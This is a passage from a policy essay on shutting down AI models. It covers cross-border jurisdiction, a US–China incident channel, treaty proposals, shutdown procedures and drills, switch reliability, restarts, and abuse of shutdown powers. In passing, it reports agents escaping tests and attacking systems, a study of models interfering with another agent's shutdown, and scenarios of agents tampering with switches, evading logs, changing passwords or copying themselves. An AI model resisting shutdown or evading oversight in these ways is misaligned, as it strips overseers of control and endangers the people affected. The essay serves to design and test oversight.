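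Acting alone, Britain might not even reduce the number of agents, because cloud services often move work automatically when a data centre fails. If the Virginian and Irish centres had room for 25% more agents than they were running, they could take on all 2,000 of the English ones within minutes. To prevent this, Britain would need the company to disable the automatic transfer first, or the other countries to act at the same time.

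American officials might refuse to shut down the model because their armed forces use it. Britain could close the English data centre, and the Commission could ask the company to withdraw from the European market, but the agents in Virginia could continue their attacks. European governments would then have to block the traffic, disconnect the hospitals and put diplomatic pressure on Washington. A European court order would have little effect on machines in Virginia unless the company chose to obey it or had assets in Europe that a court could seize.

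If Ireland refused to consent to an American shutdown order, the company could still obey the order by stopping its own software in Ireland. The refusal would matter only if the Irish government tried to prevent this, perhaps because Irish hospitals relied on the model. An Irish court might then order the company to keep the service running, and the company would have to choose which country to disobey. The EU's "blocking statute" addresses a similar conflict by forbidding European companies from complying with certain American sanctions.

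If the developer has instead licensed the model to an independent local company that runs its own copy, an American order to the developer would accomplish little, because only the local company or its government could be sure of shutting the copy down. Microsoft's cloud service in China, which the Chinese company 21Vianet operates, works somewhat like this.

A data centre's owner may also be subject to another country's laws. Onwurah told the Commons that Amazon and Microsoft have 70% to 80% of Britain's public cloud market, by the competition regulator's estimate. She added that American law can compel them to hand over data they hold in Britain. An American cloud company in England could therefore receive contradictory orders from London and Washington. The governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that a host country may always stop the copies on its own territory, and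 by setting up a joint procedure for deciding when every copy must stop.

### The US–China incident channel

None of these orders would reach a Chinese company's model running in China. To have such a model shut down, an American official would probably have to start by contacting Beijing. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

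A channel of this kind could prevent the delay that made the Hugging Face attack hard to understand. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese company, Chinese investigators might reasonably suspect American spies. A quick message admitting that the agents had escaped from a test could prevent retaliation, and the two sides could compare records to identify which systems to stop. But the channel would give neither government legal authority over the other's companies, and it would help only if someone answers, believes the message and can act on it at home.

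Earlier hotlines show that a connection alone isn't enough. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after slow communications made the Cuban Missile Crisis more dangerous. The United States and China have had a defence telephone link since 2008, but when American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call. An AI channel would need staff on duty at all hours who could contact the major developers directly, and political leaders would have to let them use it during a dispute.

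Each government would also have reasons to distrust what the other said. Asking a rival to shut down its best model would be an easy way to slow the rival down. Proving the request was honest might require handing over network records that revealed a hospital's weaknesses or an intelligence agency's methods. The government responsible for the model might deny the problem to avoid embarrassment.

A false request can do less damage if governments first ask for something mild and reversible. The Chinese government might refuse to stop a national service based on an American message, but agree to suspend 50 accounts for six hours while its own engineers checked the evidence. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on stronger measures for agents that a mild step could not contain.

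Scientists from China, the United States and other countries proposed this kind of preparation in Venice in 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They recommended agreements through which national AI safety authorities would share information about incidents, decide on warning signs and prepare contingency plans. Governments could test such agreements with joint drills. Each country could run a harmless agent on a few isolated machines, and the other could report it through the channel. Observers would measure how long it took to reach the right official, find the machines and confirm that the agent had stopped. Because the incident would be invented, both governments could practise without exposing real models or weaknesses.

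### An international off switch

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants governments to build the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development and use around the world. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this capacity an "off switch". Once governments had built it, they could use it to impose a long halt. MIRI's researchers favour a halt because they think that people do not yet know how to control AI systems much more capable than humans, and that the first failure could be fatal.

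A later MIRI paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes a possible treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about 20 times the proposed limit. Governments would also keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in facilities that inspectors could monitor.

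The small size of that group makes it hard to break the limit in secret. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. If 16 of them ran at 40% of that speed, they would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A cheat would therefore need many more chips, which would be easier to find because they use more electricity and someone has to supply them.

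Verification would still be difficult. Neither government could start with a complete list of who owns advanced chips, because some chips are smuggled. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared building but might miss an undeclared building. They would also have to find out what the declared chips were doing without learning military or commercial secrets.

Better training methods would also weaken a fixed limit. If researchers cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after three years a run at the limit would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today, which is more than GPT-4's training is estimated to have used. MIRI's agreement would therefore restrict some AI research too, but a few people working on an algorithm would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a warehouse full of chips.

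The political objection is that each government would have to give up an advantage while trusting its main rival to do the same. A country that secretly continued development for a year might gain a lead that the others could not close. The treaty would also need a way to respond to countries that broke its rules or refused to join. Trade sanctions might take too long to work, while sabotaging a data centre could start a conflict between nuclear powers. MIRI's argument is persuasive only to people who think continued development is more dangerous than these risks. But in an emergency, governments that reject a long halt could still use some of the same preparations, such as a register of large data centres and agreed procedures for inspecting them.

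## Carrying out, testing and reversing a shutdown

Once someone with authority has decided to stop a model, people in several organisations must carry out the decision, most of them for the first time. The table lists the steps from the arrival of a shutdown order to the restart. The AI Kill Switch Act, which is still a bill, covers some of these steps and leaves most of the detail to companies or later rules.

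| Step | Who has to do it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the order | The developer's duty officer and the issuing authority | A forged order gets through, or staff spend hours checking a genuine one |
| Find every running copy | The developer, cloud providers and customers | A copy is missing from everyone's records |
| Isolate and stop the copies | Whoever controls each machine or account | A backup system restarts the work elsewhere |
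| Preserve evidence | The developer and the owners of the machines | Switching off a machine erases its memory |
| Warn users | The developer and companies that resell access | The warning arrives after the service has stopped |
| Move essential services to a fallback | Hospitals, banks and other customers | The fallback depends on the same model |
| Confirm the stop | Officials or an independent verifier | They check only the developer's own dashboard |
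| Approve a restart | The authority that gave the order, with the developer | The fault is still there |

### From the order to the last running copy

A criminal who could forge a shutdown order could take down a service that millions of people use. To prevent this, the duty officer could check a digital signature, or call the authority back on a number agreed in advance. Each order should also carry a unique number and an expiry time, so that nobody can record a genuine order and send it again later. Staff can suspend the agents named in the order while they make these checks, because a suspension is easy to reverse.

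To find every copy, staff need good records made before the emergency. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with allied agencies, recommends keeping a registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent that is not on it. The last rule is especially useful in an emergency because agents can start sub-agents that their operators don't see. If 412 agents are running and only 400 of them are on the registry, staff can cut off the other 12 before working out what they are.

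Customers also have to search their own systems. After the June order against Anthropic's models, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to look for aliases, routing rules and outside platforms that might still send requests to the suspended models. It also advised them to check their software's fallback behaviour. Some programs switch automatically to a second model when the first stops responding. This keeps an office working, but an agent that a criminal has hijacked by changing its instructions might also keep running on another company's model.

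No search is certain to find every copy of an AI system, but comparing two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many are missing. Suppose cloud billing records show 90 copies, network logs show 80, and 72 appear in both. The logs therefore include 72 of the 90 copies in the billing records, or 80%. If they include the same share of all copies, there are about 100 in total. The two searches found 98 between them, so about two are still missing. The estimate will be too low if some copies avoid both kinds of record, as a capable agent might try to do.

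When a copy of an agent must be shut down, it is usually better for staff to disconnect its machine from the network, save the machine's working memory and then switch it off. Switching off the machine erases that memory, which may hold the only trace investigators have of what the agent was about to do. Disconnecting it first prevents most outside harm, so the short delay is dangerous mainly when the agent can damage something on the machine itself. The Australian guidance also recommends preventing agents from writing to the logs, so that they cannot alter the evidence.

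In August 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to make sure they can halt agents immediately, if necessary by cutting their network access and their connection to the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the centre also wants organisations to keep track of agents' keys and logged-in sessions. Sessions are easy to forget, and changing a password may leave an existing one open.

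Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has already started. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Staff then have to find out whether the payment is still pending and whether they can cancel it. They should be careful how they warn people about the shutdown, since an agent with access to the company's email could read the warning.

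### Hospitals, banks and other dependent services

NEPIC noted that British customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June without warning. They could still switch to Anthropic's other models. A wider shutdown would be harder to cope with, especially as these models move into essential services. Anthropic has announced partnerships to bring Claude, its family of models, into systems that banks, airlines and healthcare companies use.

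Suppose a hospital uses one model to write discharge letters and to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. If the model is shut down, the letters can wait a day, but emergency patients still need to be sorted immediately, so the hospital needs nurses who regularly practise doing this without the model. A bank that uses a model to detect fraud has a less obvious fallback. Without the model, it could block more payments and inconvenience honest customers, or approve more and let some fraud through. It might decide in advance to approve small transfers automatically and have staff check large ones.

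Switching to another company's model may not work if everyone tries it at once. Imagine three developers that each handle 100 million requests a day and have room for 20 million more. If one has to stop, its customers will send 100 million requests to two competitors with room for only 40 million. Hospitals would need reserved capacity to avoid competing with less urgent uses, such as holiday planning. Greenberg Traurig adds that a replacement model may need its own review against a customer's data restrictions and industry rules, which is hard to do during an emergency.

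There is a good case for requiring fallback plans from services whose sudden loss could kill people or stop payments. A hospital that skips planning saves money, but its patients bear much of the risk. Fallback plans would also make it easier to use a shutdown power when justified. In the earlier example of an official deciding whether to act on an alarm, a shutdown cost $400 million and was worthwhile if the chance of an emergency was above 0.8%. If fallback plans halved that cost, the threshold would fall to 0.4%.

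Regulators could prepare for the sudden loss of an AI model without creating a new system, by adding it to the exercises that many banks and hospitals must already run. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025, requires them to test their continuity plans at least once a year and to have exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical functions. American hospitals that take part in Medicare must have emergency plans and hold two exercises a year.

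A requirement for every business would be excessive. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models, and they have less money for alternatives. A small design studio can reasonably decide to stop work for a day. It would still benefit from listing the models it uses and the work that depends on each, which is Guccione's cheapest suggestion.

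### How Knight Capital failed to stop its own software

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroking firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it could not stop a faulty program quickly enough. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how this happened.

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to count the shares it traded and stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not retest the program. Power Peg's ability to stop had therefore been broken for about seven years when the new orders accidentally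 activated it.

The server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Its final loss averaged about $10 million a minute over that period.

Knight had several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 automated emails that referred to Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the servers from sending orders. Senior staff saw the account filling up but could not quickly tell why. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers looked for the problem while the system kept trading.

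In one attempted repair, the engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made things worse by activating Power Peg on those as well. A similar problem could arise under the AI Kill Switch Act, which asks officials to consider moving dependent services to an earlier version of a model. An earlier version is a safe fallback only if someone has recently tested it with the rest of the current system.

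The law already required brokers to have controls that would block erroneous orders, to review those controls regularly and to have the chief executive certify them every year. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order-sending system malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). That was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost it, so Knight had failed to build a working switch despite a very strong financial reason to do so. An AI developer's certificate that it has a kill switch would similarly be weak evidence that the switch works.

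### What reactors and chemical plants do differently

Nuclear engineers design emergency stops so that many failures cause a shutdown instead of preventing one. In a common type of reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. An emergency stop cuts the current, and gravity drops the rods into the core, where they stop the chain reaction. A power cut has the same effect. Expiring chip licences apply this idea to AI, and a company could similarly give its agents credentials that expire after ten minutes unless a separate system renews them.

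The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's general design criteria require enough backup equipment that no single failure can disable a reactor's protection system. Operators must also be able to test parts of the system while the reactor is running. Many reactors use four sets of sensors and shut down when any two detect danger, so one faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. The criteria also call for the protection system to be separate from the ordinary controls. An AI company could likewise make sure that an agent managing its servers has no access to the system that would shut the agent down.

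Backup equipment is less helpful when both copies have the same fault. In February 1983, both automatic trip breakers at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed to open, and operators shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later. The breakers had failed in the same way three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual trip at almost the same moment. A successful shutdown can hide a broken switch, so investigators should check which control stopped the system.

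Chemical plants use similar protection, known as a safety instrumented system. For example, when a sensor detects excessive pressure, a controller closes a valve. An international standard, IEC 61511, grades these systems by how often they fail when needed. The lowest grade allows a failure rate between one in 100 and one in 10 emergencies, and each higher grade requires a rate ten times lower.

Closing an emergency shutdown valve completely would stop production, so operators often move it part of the way to check that it isn't stuck. An AI company could likewise stop 1% of its servers every week. This would show that the shutdown command works on those servers, but not that the company could stop all its servers at once.

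### How often to test a switch

A device that people rarely use can be broken for a long time before anyone finds out. Safety engineers estimate the risk with a simple formula:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ (undetected failure rate × test interval) / 2

The formula divides by two because a device that fails at a random time between tests stays broken, on average, for half the interval. Suppose a shutdown control develops a hidden fault once a decade, or 0.1 times a year. With annual tests, the chance that it will fail in an emergency is 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5%. With monthly tests, it is 0.1 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.4%.

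This assumes every test finds every fault. Suppose the monthly test finds 80% of faults, and only a full annual exercise finds the rest. The chance of failure is then 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 1.3%. Three quarters of that risk comes from the faults the monthly test misses, so improving the test would reduce the risk more than running it every week.

The company also has to know the failure rate, which is hard to estimate for a new kind of switch. If it tested its switch every month for three years and never found a fault, the true rate could still be as high as about one fault a year, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, the switch would fail in about 4% of emergencies, ten times the figure in the example.

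The formula also assumes that faults occur at random and at a steady rate, which is a more serious problem for AI. Software often fails because somebody has changed something, as Knight did in 2005, rather than because it has worn out, as a valve does. A company should therefore test its switch after every significant change as well as on fixed dates.

An agent might also interfere with its own switch, and it would be most likely to do so during an emergency. Suppose random faults disable a switch in 0.4% of emergencies, and the agent disables it in 20% of the others. The switch will then fail in about 20% of emergencies. Testing every day would reduce the 0.4% almost to zero but leave the total at about 20%, unless a test fell between the tampering and the emergency.

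According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, Amelie Knecht and colleagues tested whether 17 AI models would interfere with the shutdown of another agent. The models interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. These were controlled experiments, so the figures cannot be used directly in the formula, but they suggest that one agent's switch may need protection from other agents too.

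Human attackers can also target a safety system. In 2017 hackers installed malicious software, later known as Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. People discovered the attack because the hackers made a mistake that shut the plant down. If they had not made that mistake, a formula that estimates reliability from how parts wear out would have given the plant's managers false confidence in the safety system.

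### What a shutdown drill should measure

The American cybersecurity agency CISA held the federal government's first exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes a four-hour simulation in which more than 50 experts practised sharing information and working together. Discussion-based exercises like this can reveal that participants lack the right contact details, but they cannot show whether a running agent will stop.

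Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they are inactive and have lost their access. The organisation should test agents working as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what a group can do.

In a hypothetical drill, a developer runs 500 harmless agents. The organisers secretly start 20 more through customer accounts, then send the developer a shutdown order.

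| What the organisers measure | Result | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time to authenticate the order | 6 minutes | The procedure works |
| Agents stopped | All 500 known agents and 17 of the 20 hidden ones | Its records miss some customer accounts |
| Last action by a known agent | 52 minutes after the order | It was wrong to confirm the stop after 30 minutes |
| Access that still works | 4 logged-in sessions | Changing passwords did not end the sessions |
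| Unfinished instructions | 11 test payments | Nobody was responsible for cancelling them |
| Complete logs | 480 of the 520 agents | It could not fully investigate the other 40 |
| Time for a mock hospital to switch to its fallback | 25 minutes, against a limit of 10 | Nurses need more practice |

The company would probably have reported a success if it had checked only its 500 known agents. This is a good reason to have outsiders plan the drill and to hold some drills without warning the staff who will respond.

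People with legal authority should also take part in shutdown drills. The Financial Express reports that Oren Perez, in a paper on the law of stopping AI, studied 1,213 AI incidents and found that about 80% had no usable way to stop the system, and that in four out of five of those cases the missing part was legal, not technical. The result depends on what Perez counts as usable, but a drill for engineers alone would miss a legal gap.

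Drills can cause accidents. In October 2011 Knight tested its recovery system over a weekend, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. A drill plan should include a check that everything has returned to normal.

### Deciding on a restart

The return of Fable 5 is the best recent example of a restart after a government order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company restored the model on its own services on 1 July, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms to follow. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to an older model. The filter also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

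The condition Anthropic had to meet is less clear. Anthropic says government researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that good, the test results alone do not explain why the model was too dangerous in June and safe enough in July. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, but engineers cannot test for that.

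Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The proposal is voluntary and unfinished, but officials could use a scale like this to set a clearer restart rule, such as a maximum score that outside testers must confirm.

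After an incident with an autonomous agent, a restart should depend on more than a repaired model:

- Investigators understand the cause, or have added controls that would work without knowing it.
- People who did not design the repair have tried to reproduce the incident and failed.
- Staff have removed leftover programs, replaced stolen credentials and corrected altered records.
- The shutdown control has passed a new test since the repair.

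Gulf News recommends agreeing, before any incident, on who can approve a restart. A developer loses money every day its model is off, so it may restart the model too soon. An official may wait too long, because the public will blame the official for a second incident but may never notice the harm caused by delay. Requiring both to give written reasons would make either mistake easier to spot.

A gradual restart limits the harm from any fault that remains. Suppose a model normally receives 10 million requests a day, and a remaining fault appears once in every 100,000 requests. If the company restores 1% of the traffic, the fault will appear about once a day on average. It would still have a 37% chance of not appearing in one day, but only a 5% chance of not appearing in three, so the company should wait at least three days before restoring more traffic. Some faults may appear only when an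 agent has valuable access, such as the ability to make payments, so the company should restore those permissions in stages too.

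## How a shutdown power could be abused, and how to limit it

An official who decides when a model may restart can also keep it switched off for reasons unrelated to safety. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that the House bill is far more likely to lead to misuse or unforeseen problems than to stop a cyberattack in time.

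Public alarm could make misuse easier. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. Frightened voters may accept a vaguely defined shutdown power that they would otherwise question, and forgive an official who uses it on weak evidence.

### Retaliation against a company

Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration is the best reason to take political retaliation seriously. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI contractors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The New Republic's *Who's Deciding Where the Bombs Drop in Iran?* reports that Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. A day after Anthropic publicly refused to drop them, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete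 Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally applies to companies such as Huawei.

Strict enforcement of that label could have cut Anthropic off from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google and perhaps killed the company, according to Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. The blog considered the label more of a threat than an all-out attack, since talks soon resumed.

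Fifteen weeks later the Commerce Department issued the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The public evidence does not show that the quarrel caused the order. Officials had another explanation, the jailbreak, and they lifted the controls within three weeks. But the department gave no reasons in its letter and had published no standard, so outsiders could not rule out retaliation. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of Rozenshtein's essay, describes the shutdown power as enormous and lacking a coherent legal framework.

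Rep. Ted Lieu argues that a statute would supply the framework, and calls for "clear authority and process" in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). This is a good argument if the new power replaces the improvised ones. However, the House bill leaves export controls as they are, so an official who wanted to punish a company could use whichever law was easier.

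State officials have political interests too. CalMatters reports that Newsom, whom many expect to run for president, attacked Trump when he released California's shutdown plan, the same week the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. If California also had a shutdown power, OpenAI might reasonably wonder whether an order was meant to push it into a settlement, even if the lawsuit were well founded.

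### Speech and vague triggers

Thierer also has First Amendment concerns, especially about a switch for information and communications systems. People use AI models to write, translate and look things up, so shutting one down interrupts a lot of lawful expression.

Supporters can answer that an order would be based on what a system did, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, not on opinions in its answers. American law gives some support to this distinction. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York officials close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. Two of the justices in the majority added that the case would have been different if the officials had used the prostitution as a pretext for suppressing books.

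One clause of the U.S. House of Representatives draft would make it easier to use an incident as a pretext. It would require companies to be able to suspend any user or "use pattern" that the Secretary identified as posing a risk of violating the law or the model's terms of service, and an emergency order could include such a suspension. Suppose an agent sabotages a factory, and the Secretary also suspends people who are using the same model to plan a protest that might block a road. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so a court should reject that part of it. But the Secretary would decide first, and the protesters would have no right of appeal under the bill. Congress could remove the terms-of-service ground with little loss, because a dangerous user would usually also pose a risk of a covered incident.

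The definition of loss of control is also loose, because it includes disobeying an instruction in "another high-stakes context", which the bill does not define. Teachers often call final exams high-stakes, so a grading program that ignored an instruction about partial credit might qualify. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that the bill leaves far too much to the discretion of CISA, the cybersecurity agency that would run the scheme.

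Lawmakers have a reason to write broad definitions, since nobody can list every way an AI system might fail. OpenAI's staff, for example, did not expect their agents to build a message board. But this unpredictability is a better argument for broad reporting duties than for a broad power to shut a model down.

### Competition and a false sense of safety

Thierer fears that American companies will face a burden that Chinese companies don't. He compares AI to commercial drones, where he thinks years of American paperwork let China dominate the market. CyberScoop adds that foreign governments may not want to run American AI agents if the US government can have them switched off.

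Moran, the bill's Republican sponsor, says that AI should keep advancing, and Beall expects reliable switches to win customers. The bill's revenue threshold also exempts start-ups. The June order gave foreign governments a reason to worry even without a kill-switch law. A law with published limits might worry them less than the present uncertainty does, but a broad power with weak limits would confirm their fears.

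A required switch could also make people less careful. Thierer expects companies to meet the government's minimum standard and stop there "as opposed to competing on safety". TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that no shutdown power would have prevented Anthropic's models from reaching real systems during tests, because a misconfigured network was the cause. In HeadTopics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, warns that nobody can guarantee a switch would work, particularly if a model has copied itself to household devices. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI has changed the passwords on its own servers. An order to the company would then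 be useless unless the company had another way to cut the machines off.

Lieu's case for urgency partly answers this objection. He points out in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that closed-weight models, which their developers are best placed to stop, are already hacking other companies. A switch that works only for these models is still worth having, provided that lawmakers do not treat it as a reason to relax security or testing.

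### The switch as a target

CyberScoop calls a mandatory kill switch a backdoor, meaning a deliberately built weakness that attackers will try to exploit. Its example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while still letting the government read them. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later.

The flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories demonstrated, let users forge the data field that gave the government access, so they could keep the encryption while locking the government out. A kill switch with an equivalent flaw would appear to work in inspections but leave a dangerous system running. This parallel differs slightly from the one CyberScoop suggests.

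CyberScoop acknowledges that the analogy is limited because the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. Another difference is that the House bill does not give the government its own connection to a company's servers. Developers already have controls that can stop their hosted models, and criminals can already try to steal those controls. The bill would add the risk of a forged order, and it might encourage companies to replace their several controls with one central control.

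A government could increase the danger by connecting every developer's switch to a single console. Whoever broke into it could stop all the leading models at once, along with the hospitals and banks that use them. It is safer for officials to send a signed order that each company's staff check and carry out, even if this takes a few minutes longer. Chip-level switches need more caution, because they would give an outside authority direct control.

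### What internet shutdowns show

Congress had a similar argument in 2010. That June, Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced a cybersecurity bill that would have let the president impose emergency measures on critical infrastructure. Opponents called it an "internet kill switch". Lieberman weakened his case by telling CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that America needed the same ability.

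The bill had some of the limits that people now propose for AI. Emergency measures would have expired after 30 days unless the president extended them, and they would have had to be the least disruptive measures feasible. The sponsors argued that this was narrower than the president's existing power under section 706 of the Communications Act. In 2011 they introduced a version that expressly denied anyone the authority to shut down the internet, but Congress did not pass that either. Reason attributes the defeat partly to fears about speech and about creating a single point of failure. The older and vaguer power stayed in force, and blocking a new emergency power does not protect people when officials already have a worse one.

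The critics' fears had become much more concrete in January 2011, when the Egyptian government ordered telecommunications companies to cut off almost the whole country's internet access for about five days during mass protests. The OECD put the direct cost at $90 million or more. Vodafone complained that the authorities had also used emergency powers to make it send pro-government text messages.

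Governments have since used internet shutdowns when there was no emergency. Iraq and Syria have repeatedly cut internet access for hours to stop students cheating in exams. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024.

Legal limits on a shutdown power can fail, as they did in India. The government cut off Kashmir's internet in August 2019. In January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that officials must publish shutdown orders and could not suspend access indefinitely. Officials then renewed the restrictions in a series of short orders, and fast mobile service did not return until February 2021. In December 2021 a parliamentary committee found that neither of the ministries responsible kept records of the country's shutdowns.

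Stopping one AI model is usually less drastic, since people can still read the news, phone their families and use another model. The difference is smaller if one order can stop several models, or if people come to depend on a few AI systems for most of their information.

### Testing the limits on a bad order

Suppose that ten days before an election, an AI agent at one hospital ignores an instruction but harms nobody. A Secretary who dislikes how the underlying model answers questions about the president uses the incident to shut the model down everywhere. How well would each of the proposed limits work?

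A narrow definition of an emergency is the best protection against abuse. If the law required strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe, the hospital incident would clearly not qualify. A dishonest Secretary could still claim to have secret evidence of something worse, so an independent reviewer must be able to see it.

A rule requiring the least restrictive measure would make the Secretary explain why suspending the hospital's agent was not enough. If the law required that explanation in writing, a judge would have specific reasons to check. But judges often defer to the government on national security, which limits this safeguard.

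Requiring several people to approve an order protects against both a corrupt official and a stolen key. The table assumes that each approver has a 2% chance of being corrupt or hacked and a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. These figures are invented, and the chances are assumed to be independent of one another.

| Who must approve | Chance that an improper order could go out | Chance that too few people are available |
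|---|---|---|
| One official | 2% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| All five | Almost zero | 41% |

Requiring approval from three of five people is better than relying on one official on both measures. But the calculation holds only if the approvers are independent. If the president can dismiss all five, their approval may amount to one person's decision.

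Automatic expiry would end the bad order even if nobody had the courage to cancel it. With a limit of 72 hours, the model would return a week before the election. As Kashmir shows, though, a time limit does little if the same official can keep renewing the order. The United States has a similar problem with national emergencies, which expire after a year unless the president renews them. More than 45 years after Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, presidents were still renewing it. A judge or an independent board should therefore have to approve any extension. According to UA.News, California's report recommends lifting an order once the imminent danger has passed, which is sensible but still depends on someone admitting that it has passed.

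Court review has to be very fast to matter here. In 1971 the Nixon administration won a temporary order that stopped the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper 15 days later, which was very quick for such an important case. Even at that speed, the election would be over before the model returned. California's plan would let a developer ask for a temporary injunction, which a judge might grant within a day or two. Judges would make better decisions in that time if they had technical advisers on call who were already cleared to see secret evidence.

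Public reporting might deter the Secretary from giving the order. Ryoji Morii, the founder of Insynergy, argues in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* that a clear paper trail must show why someone stopped a model. The government could announce an order immediately, publish its reasons within a few days, and withhold only details that would help an attacker. California's plan would also have the state's emergency office investigate after every order and update its safety guidance.

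Compensation is harder to design. A mistaken week-long shutdown would cost a company that earns $50 billion a year from its models nearly $1 billion in revenue, and its customers might lose more. The House bill has no compensation clause, and the US Constitution does not reliably require the government to pay for such losses. In 1941 the US Army destroyed oil depots in Manila to keep them from advancing Japanese forces, and the Supreme Court later held that the owners had no constitutional right to compensation.

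A good rule might compensate hospitals and other customers after any mistaken shutdown order, but compensate the developer only if officials lacked reasonable grounds for the order. Compensating everyone for every mistake would make officials too cautious, because a reasonable decision can turn out to be wrong. It could also reward a company whose carelessness caused the alarm. The money should come from a general fund, so that the agency can decide whether to act without worrying about its own budget.

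### Approval before, after or in advance

Most of these limits take time, and the right amount of review depends on how fast the danger grows. Suppose a real emergency does $40 million of damage an hour until the model stops, while a mistaken shutdown costs $10 million an hour until someone reverses it. An official acting alone needs one hour to issue an order. A judge needs six, but always approves justified orders and refuses 80% of mistaken ones. Under either system, a review lifts any remaining mistaken order after 48 hours.

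In a real emergency, waiting for the judge raises the damage from $40 million to $240 million. If the order is a mistake, letting the official act alone costs $480 million, while asking the judge first brings the average cost down to $96 million. Let p be the share of proposed orders that are justified. The official should act alone when:

200p > 384(1 − p)

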